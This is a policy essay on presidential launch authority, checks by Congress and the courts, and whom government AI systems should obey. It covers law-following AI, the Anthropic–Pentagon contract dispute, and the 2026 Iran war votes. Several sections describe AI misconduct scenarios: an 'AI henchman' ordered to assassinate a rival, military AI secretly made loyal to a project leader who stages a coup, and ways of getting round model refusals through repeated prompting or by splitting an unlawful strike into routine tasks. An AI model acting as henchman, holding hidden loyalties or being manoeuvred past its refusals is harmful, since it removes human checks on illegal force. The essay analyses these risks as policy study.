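The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and fund the armed forces, and make rules for them. Mulligan found no clear answer on whether Congress may restrict the use of nuclear weapons already in the arsenal.

Courts usually begin with Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. Such a president wins only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. The dispute is therefore about whether the power to start a nuclear war belongs to the president alone.

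Defenders of the president's authority compare it to authority over other battlefield decisions. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, adds that the Articles of Confederation let Congress direct military operations, and that the framers left that wording out of the Constitution that replaced them. When William Fulbright proposed in 1972 to require Congress's approval for first use, Senator Jacob Javits agreed that Congress could refuse to buy a weapon but doubted that it could tell the president how to use one it had bought. The Senate rejected Fulbright's amendment by 68 votes to 10.

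Supporters of Congress answer that its power to create nuclear forces must include the smaller power to say what they are for. Mulligan also points out that the Supreme Court has never struck down a law for interfering with the president's power to carry out military operations. And in the nine o'clock case the president would be starting the war, so there is no campaign to conduct.

Congress has the better argument when nobody has attacked, but its case is weaker after a conventional attack on the United States. Markey's bill would forbid a nuclear response even then, although the Supreme Court held during the Civil War that a president must "resist force by force" without waiting for Congress.

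Some of the proposals have legal problems. Giving cabinet officers a veto would put subordinates above the commander in chief, and Mulligan notes that even a duty to consult them might be open to challenge. Betts and Waxman reply that certificates help ensure that the military carries out the president's real commands. Their argument is convincing for the certificate that the order is genuine, but less so for the one that lets an attorney general block it.

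In *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself, which makes the veto held by Stone's committee look even more doubtful. Stone answered that *Chadha* concerned ordinary regulation, which Congress has time to change by passing a law, while his committee would exercise Congress's own war power in an emergency. A court might accept this argument, but the Speaker's veto under the succession proposal would probably face the same objection.

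A president could avoid most of these problems by adopting a concurrence rule voluntarily. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), which backs a similar two-official rule, says that Congress can only endorse such a change and that the administration has to make it. But a later president could cancel the rule just as easily, and so could the same president just before ordering escalation.

Judges often decline to settle war powers disputes, so the courts might never rule on whether the consent statute is constitutional. A commander who received the nine o'clock order without the required consent would then have to decide that himself, and the president's lawyers would surely tell him the statute was unconstitutional. He would still be better off than a commander today, who has no statute to cite.

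### Deterrence, allies and time

American and NATO strategy has always kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to deter a conventional invasion of an ally. In August 1984 the Pentagon's lawyers told Stone's organisation that an additional procedural step would have a "probable adverse effect" on NATO's deterrence. Singh similarly worries that if congressional leaders deadlocked or dissented openly in a crisis, an adversary might stop believing the president's threats. Singh would accept requiring agreement within the executive branch, where any disagreement would stay private, but thinks proposals involving Congress are the worst options.

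Stone replied that his committee could meet in secret, so an enemy could never rule out a first strike. He added that the committee's approval could serve as a public warning, which would be much safer than firing a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. He noted that the United States was already committed to consulting its fifteen NATO allies if time allowed, and thought the allies could hardly object if a president also consulted Congress.

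Singh is right that the requirement would have some drawback, since South Korea might reasonably wonder whether an opposition leader in Washington would vote to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. But a conventional war leaves time to ask for consent. Kenneth Rush, a former deputy secretary of defense, testified in 1973 that nobody could plausibly expect an enemy to overrun American nuclear forces in Europe within two days. Still, *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif 2017) reports that all three witnesses at the 2017 hearing opposed requiring a second signature for a first strike.

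The easiest objection to answer is that requiring a second signature would delay the response to an attack. Most of the proposals exempt retaliation, and Gronlund and colleagues would let the president act alone if there is no time to find anyone else.

The exemptions create a different difficulty when the president says an enemy is about to attack. Betts and Waxman exempt "conditions of enemy attack" without saying whether an expected attack counts. In his article, Stone concedes that a president might strike alone to forestall a nuclear attack, but the Federation's 1975 bill contains no such exception. Peters's bill is much clearer, because its exception for warnings applies only after sensors have detected a missile headed for the United States or an allied country. A new law should copy this exception, because secret intelligence of a coming attack would not be enough to trigger it.

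### How other nuclear states decide

Other governments assign this authority differently. The British government has stated that the final decision "rests solely" with the prime minister, who would consult the Cabinet and the sovereign if time allowed. In France, the president decides. Stone's organisation recorded both rules in 1984, and in 2018 Singh still counted both countries among the most centralised systems.

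India's official doctrine, published in 2003, gives the decision to a political council that the prime minister chairs. A 2010 law put Pakistan's weapons under a National Command Authority, which the prime minister also chairs and which includes military chiefs. Singh describes both countries as more collective than the United States. Russia's published doctrine assigns the decision to the president, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases too. Outsiders don't know whether the president needs their agreement. Singh places Russia somewhere in the middle and says it is hard to identify exactly who has authority.

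These examples show that a nuclear power's rules can give a group a formal role in launch decisions. They provide little evidence about whether the group would restrain its leader, because no government has tested its procedure with a real launch order since 1945. A council whose members all depend on the prime minister might agree to a launch as readily as an American cabinet would.

### The war with Iran

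The debate became more urgent after the United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In April, Peters argued in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* (2026) that the war was a reason to pass his bill. At the end of April, 36 doctors and mental health specialists called for President Trump's lawful removal on medical grounds. They said his sole authority over nuclear weapons made his condition a danger to all Americans, according to IPPNW's *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026).

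On May 26, in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott called for Trump to be restrained, warning that he showed many of the psychological traits that can lead to unwise nuclear use. Outsiders can easily misjudge a leader's mind. But even if they were right, senior officials had no legal power to stop him, and Congress had not passed a law that would give them that power.

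Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published testimony in which Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate that the department was "increasing" the nuclear options available to the president. In April another official, Robert Kadlec, had asked Congress for a nuclear cruise missile that ships or submarines could launch. Colby said the aim was to deter or respond to a nuclear contingency, and he was not announcing a plan to strike Iran. But a president could order each new option without a fresh legal review. As a modest safeguard, NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* suggests that lawyers from several departments review each prepared option and that the secretary of defense be required to approve it, though a president could still misuse an approved plan.

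Trump said repeatedly that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons. In April he told reporters that nobody should ever be allowed to use them. When asked on August 31 whether he had ruled out a nuclear strike on Iran, he replied, "What a stupid question," and said Iran was already defeated (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*). In October he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Political Wire, *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran*, 2026).

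Campaigners were not reassured. On October 28, Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) asked organisations to sign a statement to Congress about what it called multiple threats to use nuclear weapons after the midterm elections. Two days later, more than 200 groups had signed, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). The commentator Tucker Carlson also warned that Trump might consider a strike. Altman's *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?* (2026) called the idea absurd but said it needed discussing.

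Trump's public denials are some evidence that he had no such plan, but they don't bind him, since he could change his mind without anyone's consent. No law required him to ask Congress about a nuclear strike, so the campaign's organisers had little leverage and hoped that public reaction would influence his decision.

The bills that would change this have made little progress. The Senate sent Markey's bill to its Foreign Relations Committee in January 2025. Markey also drafted a version of it, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), as an amendment to the annual defense bill, but it has not become law. PolicySoup's pages on the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* and *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* still listed both House bills in committee in mid-2026. Any bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse,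 and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

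## Whom should state AI obey when the head of government gives the order?

State AI should normally obey the head of government, but it should refuse to commit obvious crimes or help overthrow the constitution, whoever gives the order. The choice is much harder when an order's legality is unclear, because a system that rejected the government's own reading of the law would be using a power that nobody had voted to give it. None of the main proposals would stop an order that is lawful but reckless.

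### The people who would no longer be there

All the checks described so far depended on people. Officials such as Elliot Richardson and James Schlesinger could not cancel a president's orders, but they could delay them or alert other people. If AI systems took over planning, legal review and the transmission of orders, an order might reach the weapons without passing through anyone who could do either.

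The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives several reasons why human subordinates sometimes resist a president. They have some legal protection if they refuse to break the law, may be prosecuted under a later president if they comply, and have their own moral and political commitments. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Law-Following AI* that officials who wilfully violate people's constitutional rights can go to prison. An AI system has no job to lose and cannot go to prison. It will refuse an illegal order only if its developers have trained it to.

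Fewer people would also be able to expose wrongdoing. Many scandals, including the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, came out because somebody in government spoke up. Government AI will have to keep secrets, and LawAI expects that officials may therefore rely on it for their most controversial work. But secrecy can also protect people, since a leak about the surprise air strike could get pilots killed.

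AI can quickly reduce the number of people involved. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon program that analyses video with AI, can do work that once took 2,000. If one analyst in a hundred would object to helping with an illegal strike, an office of 2,000 would have about 20 objectors, while an office of 20 would have an 18% chance of having at least one.

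Copies of a model are also less independent than officials. In the earlier calculation, three officials who each refuse a bad order half the time let it through 12.5% of the time. If three copies of one model do those jobs and always give the same answer, the order gets through 50% of the time, the same as with one official. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group could seize power, recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers. This would restore some independence, though a president could still give the order to the most compliant system.

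### Why it is not enough that a human decides

The usual reassurance about military AI is that a human will make the important decisions. Congress applied this idea in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy statement does not give those people a right to refuse.

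Like the locks and the two-person rule, the policy helps prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake. But when the president gives a reckless order, a human has already decided, and the policy reserves that decision for the person whose judgement is in question.

The requirement for human action further down the chain of command might help a little, because it keeps some people involved who could refuse. But they may know no more than a missile crew does now. If a system has planned the strike, checked its legality and confirmed the president's identity, the officer who presses the button sees only a valid order and a note that lawyers have approved it.

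Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warns that rules requiring a human in the loop could become "mere rubber-stamping". He also describes a scenario in which the human comes in too late. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military's AI probes the power grid on the American east coast. A system at Cyber Command counterattacks under authority that officials delegated in advance, and disables the other country's air defences within about three minutes. An officer learns of this at 3:51, and the president at breakfast.

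A rule that a human must approve each counterattack would fix that problem, but it wouldn't stop a president who was awake at 3:47 and wanted a bigger attack. To prevent that, the person who approves the counterattack must be someone other than the president, with enough time and information to judge the order and a legal right to stop it.

### The case for obeying the elected executive

The simplest rule is that state AI carries out the elected executive's orders and leaves their legality to government lawyers, courts and voters. The main argument for this rule is that voters chose the president and can choose a different one at the next election, while nobody elected the planning system or the engineers who trained it.

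The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning to strengthen presidents' control over their subordinates, stressing in a 2020 case that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole country. By this reasoning, Rozenshtein notes, a system that applied the president's preferences to millions of government decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. He finds this conclusion absurd, but a defender of presidential control could accept it.

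Obedience has practical advantages too. The president may have intelligence that the planning system lacks. An enemy that learned which orders the system refuses could exploit this, for instance by parking missile launchers beside hospitals. Resistance from below can also work against peace. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders as president and "nothing will happen". A president needs obedient subordinates to call off a strike or bring troops home, as well as to attack.

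These are good arguments for obeying most orders, but they are weaker for orders to escalate. Voters cannot reverse an air strike, judges usually decline to rule on war powers, and the president can dismiss the government's lawyers. Obedient AI would also change the present arrangement. Presidents have always had to work through people who might object, leak or delay. If AI replaced those people, presidents would gain a great deal of power that Congress never voted to give them.

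### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government should be "law-following", meaning loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. The alternative they fear is an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. A henchman may obey the law for long periods to keep its principal out of trouble, just as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the cargo. It would stop obeying once its principal was likely to gain more than they lost from breaking the law.

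This matters particularly for a president, who may have little to fear from the courts. In a scenario that O'Keefe and colleagues set in 2032, President Palmer is losing an election to Senator Stephens. She uses an AI adviser to secretly order a team of military AI agents to assassinate him. After the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity, Palmer might believe that nobody could prosecute her. The killing would still be murder, so a law-following agent would refuse the order, while an AI henchman would have little reason not to carry it out.

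The proposal would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Before an agency could deploy an agent in a sensitive role, someone would have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey core criminal and constitutional law. They do not require perfect obedience to every rule, and they leave open whether an agent may sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

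They also argue that, in a democracy, the law is a more legitimate standard for AI than a company's values, because elected legislatures wrote it. This is the proposal's biggest advantage over training an AI system to do whatever its developer thinks is right. A president who objects to a law can ask Congress to change it.

### A rule against coups only

A narrower rule would only forbid state AI from helping to overthrow the constitutional order. Forethought recommends that developers put this ban in their models' rules and in their government contracts, along with a broader duty to follow the law. Someone who finds the broader duty too intrusive could keep only the ban.

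The ban deals with a weakness in automated forces. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Coups elsewhere have succeeded with only a few battalions. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to buy combat robots in a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which should prevail. A leader could then use part of the army to stay in power without persuading any soldiers.

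The narrow rule has a better chance of wide agreement than the broad one. It would not interfere with ordinary government, and a leader who supports it gains protection against rivals. Applying it still requires judgement in borderline cases, such as when a president postpones an election during a war and officials disagree about whether that is legal.

Its weakness is that it does not cover a disastrous foreign war, because such a war is not a coup. In 1974 it would have covered an order calling Marines to the White House, which Schlesinger feared Nixon might give, but not an order for a nuclear strike on another country. The table applies the three rules to several orders.

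| Order from the president | Obey the elected executive | Follow the law | Refuse only coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb a hospital full of patients | Obeys unless government lawyers object | Refuses | Obeys |
| Launch the surprise air strike without Congress | Obeys unless government lawyers object | Depends on whose reading of the law it uses | Obeys |
| Launch the same strike after Congress has authorised force | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
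| Use troops to stay in office after losing an election | Obeys unless government lawyers object | Refuses | Refuses |

### When the president's lawyers approve the order

Suppose the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises that the president may order the surprise air strike without asking Congress, but the law-following system's analysis of the same statutes contradicts that advice. The president has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and usually delegates it to the attorney general and this office.

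If the system accepts the opinion, the president's own appointees can get it to carry out almost any order by writing a memorandum. LawAI already sees growing use of these opinions to protect legally dubious actions. A system that always deferred to them would be hard to tell apart from one that obeyed the president.

A system that relies on its own reading of the law might be right, but O’Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI agent could reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that acting on them could destabilise the legal order. An eccentric legal view repeated across every copy of a widely used model could bring much of the government to a halt, whereas one government lawyer with the same view could do only limited harm.

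They find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule, which would tie it to a human authority outside the executive. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or getting a pardon. But they acknowledge that many of the rules that bind the executive never reach a court. War powers are a prime example. In Michael New's case, judges treated the legality of his deployment as a political question, so a system that tried to predict their ruling on the air strike would probably predict that they would decline to rule.

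Relying on courts would also concentrate power in individual judges, because a single district judge could change how every law-following system in the government behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. That would reduce any one judge's influence, but the panel would have to work very fast to rule on a strike due in twelve hours.

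The most workable compromise may be the standard that already applies to soldiers. The system would accept the government lawyers' opinion unless an ordinary person could see that the order was illegal. It would refuse to bomb a hospital even if the lawyers had approved the attack, but it would help launch an air strike that Congress had not authorised. The serious drawback is that presidents could still start wars based on a doubtful legal opinion, as they can now. But the standard would preserve roughly the check that human soldiers provide, without requiring software to resolve a constitutional dispute that judges avoid.

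Even this compromise faces a constitutional objection. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require the executive to use systems that sometimes reject the president's interpretation of the law, and they leave the question open. A president could argue that such a statute takes away a power that belongs to the office. Congress could reply that it already decides what equipment the military may buy and on what terms.

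### Orders that are lawful but reckless

Now suppose the air strike is lawful, but the system forecasts a high chance of a much larger war. A law-following system would carry out the order. This is what its designers intend, because the law leaves that judgement to elected leaders.

One could add a rule that the system must refuse any strike with more than, say, a 30% chance of provoking a major war. But somebody would have to choose the number, and a forecast can be badly wrong. An enemy that learned of the threshold could also push the forecast above 30% by threatening massive retaliation, even if it was bluffing, and the system would then refuse every strike against it.

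Warning is safer than refusing. The system could show the president and the secretary of defense its forecast before the order takes effect, and explain which assumptions matter most. This may change the mind of a president who has not thought about retaliation, but one who has already decided will ignore the warning, and the system will have no other recourse unless it can refer the order to someone outside the executive.

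Congress could also make some reckless orders illegal. Senator Edward Markey's bill on nuclear first use would do this, and a law-following AI could apply the bill's simple test as easily as a commander could. Law-following AI would therefore be more useful for preventing escalation if Congress set clearer limits on the president's authority to escalate.

### What tests of refusal have shown

Some evidence suggests that models refuse openly criminal requests. In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), John Mavi, Diana Teodora Găitan and Sergio Coronado tested eight leading models with 322 prompts that asked for help violating international humanitarian law. Most of the models refused most of the unlawful requests, but they differed in how clearly and consistently they explained why. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations. The models did worse when a request used technical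 language or asked for computer code.

That last result is the most worrying for military use, because real orders are technical. A prompt that openly asks for help killing civilians makes the crime obvious, but a planning system might receive only a list of coordinates, a choice of weapons and a deadline, with no mention that one of the targets is a hospital. The order might carry the right codes and a legal opinion, and different copies of the system might each see only part of it. A model that refuses all 322 explicit requests could still help with every step of such an attack.

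Forethought raises the related problem that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to comply. A more useful test would give a model the same unlawful strike in several forms. One could describe it plainly, another could include a memorandum approving it, and a third could split it into routine tasks. The test should also include lawful strikes, because a model that refuses every order would score perfectly on the unlawful ones but be useless to an army.

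Test scores can also mislead because a person can repeat a request after the model refuses it. Suppose a model refuses an illegal order nine times in ten, each attempt is independent, and the model keeps no memory of earlier ones. Someone who tries twenty times has an 88% chance of getting it to comply at least once. If it refuses 99 times in 100, the chance is still 18%. A general would almost certainly notice if a president gave the same order twenty times. To get the same protection from a model, the government would have to log refusals and block repeated attempts.

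Newer models are much better at legal reasoning than those tested in 2025. This may help them recognise a disguised crime, but it does not ensure that they will refuse to commit it. A version built for the military may also be trained differently from the public one.

### The rules that developers publish

Developers' published rules partly address this question. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier or official might. This is close to the narrow rule against coups, and it applies even to requests from Anthropic.

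Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models. Anthropic says some models it trains for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution, so a model inside a classified military system may not follow the same rules as the one on the company's website.

OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. It would require models to accept shutdown and to fail rather than get around a rule. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training.

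These rules mainly address the danger that an AI system will escape human control. They help much less when humans disagree. If the president orders a strike and the general in charge of planning wants to stop it, "human control" does not settle whose instruction the AI should follow. Under the ordinary chain of command, it would be the president's. The companies can also revise the documents whenever they like, so the documents are a weaker guarantee than a statute.

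### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the argument over who sets limits on military AI reached the courts. In 2024 the Pentagon had begun using Claude in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

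In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

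Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts because the government had relied on more than one statute. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company and found the government's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but did not let it punish Anthropic by ordering other federal agencies to cut ties or barring military contractors from unrelated business with the company.

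In a case under a different statute, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the litigation continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

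On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

The dispute began with a contract, without Claude having to refuse an order. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the two uses even where they were legal, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for anything lawful, so the dispute was not about law-following AI. In practice, the department's lawyers would usually have decided what was lawful. Neither prohibition would have kept Claude from helping to plan the surprise air strike, as long as human pilots flew it.

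### Does a refusal give the developer a veto?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, made the government's best argument in a statement on Judge Lin's ruling. He said a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI had filed a brief for the government in the appeals court, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

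Thayer is right that a company should not decide which lawful wars a country fights. Suppose the military depended on one model, and the model's developer trained it to refuse any strike on Iran because its executives opposed that war. The executives would be overruling an elected president on a question the Constitution leaves to politicians, and even people who agreed with them about Iran should be alarmed.

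But a developer that states its terms before a sale has much less power than this. The government can refuse the terms and buy from somebody else, which is roughly what the Pentagon did. Once the military has installed Claude in a national security system, Anthropic has no back-door access to it, which the government no longer disputes, so the company could not switch the model off in the middle of an operation. Its influence comes from the contract and the training it did beforehand.

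A rule from Congress would answer more of Thayer's objection. If a statute required all military AI to refuse obvious war crimes, a refusal would enforce the public's decision rather than the company's. The developer would still have some discretion, because it would train the model to recognise war crimes and could do so too broadly or too narrowly. The government would have to run its own tests, using lawful and unlawful orders, before relying on the model.

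Replacing the supplier is also the AI equivalent of dismissing an official who refuses. It can be slower, since the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, while a president can remove a general in an afternoon. But if the military already has several models installed, an officer could switch to a more obedient one in minutes. Forethought recommends buying from several providers as a protection against coups, but doing so would make this switch easier. To stop a president from getting around a refusal this way, a statute would have to impose the same minimum rules on every model.

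The rules would also have to be public. Forethought describes an imaginary government AI project whose leader, Nathan Reeves, secretly makes the military's systems loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. His coup may well have prevented a war, but outside experts should check that a model refuses the orders it should refuse, and that nobody has given it a hidden reason to refuse other orders.

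## Which institutions could lawfully receive an objection to the head of government's order?

In the United States, only the vice president and a majority of the cabinet could lawfully cancel a president's strike order within hours, and they would first have to declare the president unable to serve. Congress can end a war by law, but it needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Judges can act in an afternoon but rarely rule on the use of force. American law gives an AI system no right to approach Congress or a court on its own.

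Suppose the planning system has shown the president its forecast that the surprise air strike will start a much larger war, and the president has confirmed the order anyway. The strike begins in twelve hours. An outside recipient is useful only if it can countermand the order, or at least act on what it knows, before the aircraft take off. Its members need permission to see the plan, and the president must not be able to fire them. The law must also allow a system inside the executive to contact them.

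### What congressional leaders and committees may learn

The president cannot dismiss members of Congress, and their office allows them to see classified information without a security clearance. In practice, though, the executive decides what to show them. In 2021, Speaker Nancy Pelosi had to telephone General Milley to ask what would prevent a reckless nuclear launch.

For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. They have no vote on the operation. They can argue with the president and later try to cut off funding, but they may not tell their colleagues what they have heard.

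An air strike by the regular armed forces would normally be a matter for the armed services committees, which can learn of it even later. The secretary of defense must notify them of certain sensitive operations within 48 hours after the event. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 to limit presidents' wars, also gives the president 48 hours to report after sending forces into hostilities, so both notices could lawfully arrive more than a day after the strike ended.

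The law on contacting Congress protects people. Nobody may stop a member of the armed forces from communicating with a member of Congress unless the communication is unlawful. Handing over a secret strike plan might be unlawful. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 offers a safer but slow route for secret information. An employee reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. The act excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an employee could not use it to report a strike that was lawful but reckless.

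A planning system is government equipment and has none of these rights. An officer who read its warning could exercise those rights, but could hardly do so within twelve hours.

### The June 2026 votes on Iran

The full House and Senate have far more power than their leaders, but the war with Iran showed how hard it is for them to stop a president. On June 3, 2026, the House voted 215 to 208 for a resolution directing President Trump to remove American forces from the fighting (Peller, 2026, *House delivers rebuke to Trump with vote to end Iran war*). The Senate agreed on June 23, 50 to 48. That was 115 days after the war began, and the first time both chambers had passed such a measure since the War Powers Resolution became law.

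The margin was also partly due to luck. According to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026), one Republican senator was in hospital and another had been travelling with Trump. If both had voted no, the vote would have tied and the resolution would have failed.

The June resolution did not stop the war because it was a concurrent resolution, which both chambers adopt but do not send to the president. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to withdraw forces from an unauthorised conflict when Congress directs it by concurrent resolution. But in *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 immigration case that also casts doubt on Jeremy Stone's committee, the Supreme Court ruled that a measure changing people's legal rights or duties must pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or veto.

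No court has applied *Chadha* to the War Powers Resolution. The campaign group Demand Progress argues that the June resolution was binding because Congress designed this kind of concurrent resolution to enforce its own power over war. Representative Gregory Meeks, who sponsored it, took the same view. But presidents have objected to the provision for such resolutions since it became law, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, and most lawyers think *Chadha* makes it unconstitutional. They are probably right, since the Court's reasoning about presentment was not limited to immigration.

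The White House dismissed the vote. An official said the resolution had no force of law and that the hostilities had ended with a ceasefire in April (Zengerle (2026), *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). But fighting continued after the vote. In July the House passed a second resolution by 214 to 208, and a Senate attempt failed by 47 to 49 (NPR, *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*). On September 24 the Senate rejected another House resolution by 49 to 50 (Hurowitz (2026), *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*).

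A joint resolution would have had the force of law, but Trump could have vetoed it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With as many members voting as in June, an override would have needed 282 votes in the House and 66 in the Senate, which was 67 and 16 more than the war's opponents had.

The June vote may still matter in court. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, explains that the executive bases much of its claim to use force without Congress's permission on Congress's long history of not objecting. A majority vote in both chambers is an objection, and it helps show that the president is acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

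Congress has more success restraining a president through its control of funding, though this can't be done within twelve hours. Anderson recalls that Trump vetoed a joint resolution on the war in Yemen during his first term, but later had to accept some limits that Congress wrote into the annual defense bills. Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution* cites the 1973 bombing of Cambodia, which Congress ended by refusing to fund it.

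The dispute would also confuse a law-following system. If the president had ordered a new strike on Iran in July, the system would have faced a resolution directing the president to stop, which a sponsor called binding and the White House called meaningless. Under the standard that applies to soldiers, the system would probably have helped with the strike, because an ordinary person could not have seen that the strike was illegal.

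### Why judges rarely stop a war

The president cannot dismiss federal judges, and a judge can issue a temporary order the day someone asks for one. But a court has to wait for a lawsuit from someone the government's action harms. Nobody outside the government would know about the surprise strike, so nobody could sue in time. Even in an open war, it is unclear who could bring such a lawsuit. Speakers at the Brookings discussion considered Congress, states and the employers of deployed troops, and thought service members had the best case.

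In July 1973, Judge Orrin Judd ordered the government to stop bombing Cambodia. Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers had brought the suit against James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense. An appeals court suspended the order. On August 4, Supreme Court Justice William Douglas reinstated it, but the other justices, consulted by telephone, overruled him the same day. The bombing continued until August 15, when Congress's ban on funding took effect.

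Judges usually avoid such cases by calling them political questions or finding them not yet ready for a court. In December 1990, 54 members of Congress asked Judge Harold Greene to stop President George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without a vote. Greene thought a court could decide the question, but not until a majority of Congress had taken a position. The June 2026 resolution supplied a majority. On July 23 Meeks and Representative John Larson introduced a measure to make the House sue Trump over it (Office of Rep. John B. Larson, *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court*, 2026). In September an Iranian American group, NIAC Action, filed its own suit to have the war declared unconstitutional. Either suit has a better chance than the 1990 one did, but such a case will probably take months or years.

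The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a more promising model for secret orders. Congress created it in 1978 to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. The chief justice chooses its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts for terms of up to seven years, so the president cannot appoint or remove them. They meet in secret and see classified evidence, and one of them is normally on duty. In an emergency the attorney general may start surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.

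This answers the problems of secrecy, speed and dismissal. But the court usually hears only the government's side, and it approves the great majority of applications. It has no power over military orders. A statute could require the president to get a similar court's approval for certain strikes, but this concurrence requirement would raise the same constitutional difficulties as the nuclear proposals. Judges could assess only whether a strike was legal, so they would have to approve one that was legal but reckless.

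Courts might still deter a president by punishing crimes afterwards, but the Supreme Court weakened that threat in *Trump v. United States* in 2024. The Court ruled six to three that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Judges may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. An order to the armed forces would almost certainly count as official. The ruling does not protect the officers who carry out the order, but the president can pardon them for federal crimes.

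### How the vice president and cabinet could take over

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment is the fastest lawful way to cancel a president's order against the president's will. It has several steps.

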